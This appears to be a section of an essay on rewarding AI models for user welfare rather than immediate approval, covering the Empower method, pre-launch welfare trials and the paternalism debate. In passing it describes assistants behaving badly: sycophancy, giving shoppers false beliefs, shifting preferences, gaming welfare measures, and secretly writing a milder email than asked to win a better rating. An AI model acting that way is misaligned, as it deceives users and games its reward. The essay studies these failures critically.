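$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{preference}}(x,y) + w\,e(x,y)$$

Here $e$ measures how far the reply leaves users with accurate beliefs and with judgements and actions that reflect their own values, and $w$ is the weight given to $e$.

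The main difficulty is measuring $e$. In the example of the exhausted user with a report due at five, Sharma and colleagues' grader classified the decisive reply as disempowering, although it was probably the more helpful one. The reward model scored that reply 0.977 points higher than the other. If the decisive reply gets an $e$ of 0 and the other gets 1, any $w$ above 0.977 reverses the choice. The assistant would leave the decision to someone who had asked for help because they couldn't think clearly. Sharma and colleagues say that people in acute crisis need safety before empowerment.

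*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant without ratings. It defines people as empowered when they can quickly reach situations with many options, and it does not try to guess their goals. The method, Empower, starts from text that people have written. A language model estimates how predictable each continuation is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.4, the running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three words and stops, leaving the less predictable choice to the person.

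This suits programming, where much of the text is routine and the design decisions matter. It is less suited to personal messages, because predictable words can be important. "I'm sorry" is easy to predict in a letter to an estranged brother, but the writer may need to decide for themselves whether to say it.

### Welfare checks before a launch

Training on a measure of welfare is risky if the measure is poor. A developer can use it more cautiously as a launch check, training the assistant as usual but holding it back if a test suggests that users will fare worse. OpenAI partly adopted this approach after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and later added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance. Those tests grade only what the assistant writes. To check welfare itself, a developer would need to follow a group of users for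 some weeks before the general release.

A developer running such a check must decide whether to block a launch only if the trial shows harm, or to allow it only if the trial rules harm out. Suppose an update would lower well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, about the smallest effect Kirk and colleagues could exclude. With 400 people in each group, the first rule would block the update only about one time in ten. The second would block it almost every time, but at that sample size it would also block nine out of ten harmless updates. With 6,400 people in each group, either rule would lead to the right decision at least 80% of the time, whether the update was harmless or did this much harm.

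Few companies would delay every update for a trial of that size. They could reserve it for changes to personality, memory or emotional tone, where the known failures have occurred. They could also release an update while keeping some users on the old version, and withdraw it if outcomes in the two groups diverge. This would let them test ordinary updates without delaying them, but a harmful update would reach many people for a few weeks.

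Anderson and colleagues make a milder proposal, under which providers would rerun the same well-being evaluations after each major update and publish whether the assistant had become more affirming or more withholding. Any provider that markets a well-being mode would also state what the mode optimises. Publication lets outsiders object, but the provider still decides whether to launch. A check is harder to over-optimise than a reward because the policy never trains on it, though that advantage fades if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

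### Preference or welfare as the target

All of these proposals assume that a developer should aim at something other than what users choose. Defenders of preference dispute this, arguing that people know their own circumstances, tastes and obligations far better than a company does, and bear the consequences of their choices. A user who wants comfort after a bad day may be right to want it. Someone who scores badly on a questionnaire about social contact may like being alone.

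The second worry is paternalism, because a developer that trains on welfare has to choose a scale, and the choice favours some ways of living over others. If the company has hundreds of millions of users, its idea of flourishing could have considerable influence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that many people can help shape rather than AI controlled by a few. A welfare target set inside a company fits poorly with that aim, even if it is well meant.

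Defenders can also apply the argument about over-optimisation to welfare measures. An assistant trained to reduce reported regret might talk users out of ambitious plans, since people who attempt little have few dramatic failures to report, or persuade them afterwards that things had gone well. An assistant trained on a loneliness questionnaire could lower the scores by teaching people to describe solitude more favourably. Welfare measures therefore need the same tests as approval, but these examples don't show that the two are equally easy to game. In the shopping experiments, a rating given after the result held up much better under training than one given before it.

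One criticism of relying on preferences is that they can rest on false information. The customers who bought the wrong television chose freely, but they did so because of a false belief the assistant had given them. A second criticism is that assistants change preferences, as Shi and colleagues found, so a company may be training on preferences its own product helped create.

A third criticism is that preferences leave out reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 philosophical paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others, argues that people form preferences from their values, and that a ranking of options loses much of what those values contain. Two people might both prefer a reply that tells them to leave their job, one because she has thought about it for a year and the other because he is furious with his manager this afternoon. The preference pair is the same, but a good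 adviser would treat them differently. The paper proposes aligning assistants with standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate. This avoids choosing a single measure of welfare, but people may disagree about the standards too, and a developer still needs a way to tell whether a reply meets them.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, partly supports both sides. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret instructions, but it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's foundation is helping people "pursue what matters to them".

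*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), contains the passage closest to this dispute. In it, OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users where its abilities are most needed, but that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. Its example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it must not treat its guess about the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz broadly approves of the document but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The Spec describes how a model should behave, and a developer could use several different reward signals to train a model to follow it.

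Anderson and colleagues are closer to OpenAI than the contrast between welfare and preference suggests. They want users to choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them and one that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it. They concede that giving users this choice doesn't remove paternalism entirely, since defaults and labels also steer people. They differ from OpenAI mostly on training, where they would reward later outcomes directly.

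### Informed and later-endorsed preference

A middle position keeps the user as the judge but defines the better reply as the one they would choose if well informed, or the one they endorse after living with the result. Hindsight feedback approximates informed preference and a regret survey approximates later endorsement, and neither requires the developer to rank ways of living.

Nobody can give a user full information, so someone still has to decide what the user should know. Telling a shopper whether a television has 8K is uncontroversial, but telling someone how most marriages like theirs turn out is less so, because the statistic may mislead them about their own. Later endorsement relies on the user's real experience instead, but the conversation may have changed the user who endorses it. For example, a user whom an assistant has talked into a conspiracy theory will probably be grateful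 for the conversation.

One safeguard is to count a label only if the reply served an aim the user stated in advance and the user later approved of the reply. For example, a user could ask for honest criticism of a business plan and later say whether they were glad they got it. This rule would exclude most cases in which the assistant persuaded a user of something false, since few people set out to acquire a false belief. It would also exclude some good advice. A person who asks for help sleeping may not want to hear about their drinking, but may be thankful a year later that the assistant brought it up.

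A reward based on later endorsement also needs limits on how the assistant earns it. Suppose a user asks for a furious email to a colleague, and the assistant writes a mild one without saying so. A week later, the user is relieved that the quarrel ended and rates the assistant highly. Training on that rating would encourage more deception. If the assistant instead wrote the email as asked and suggested waiting until morning to send it, it would respect the user's decision but might get a lower average score. Anderson and colleagues would treat truthfulness and the user's agency as separate targets alongside the outcome, with explicit limits on manipulation. The outcome score can't supply those limits, because the user may never discover what the assistant did.

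Developers could test fairly cheaply where the middle position makes a difference. They could show users two replies to their own question, record which one they chose, and ask them to choose between the same replies again a few weeks later. If users reversed 5% of their choices about code and 40% of their choices about relationships, immediate labels would be adequate for code but not for relationships. Some reversals would be random, so a comparison group should choose again after ten minutes to estimate how many. Users would still have seen the results of following only one of the replies, and the test would not distinguish users who had learned something from those who had changed their minds for bad reasons. But the later choices would form a held-out test set, which a developer could use to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when the labels come from people who know what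 happened next.
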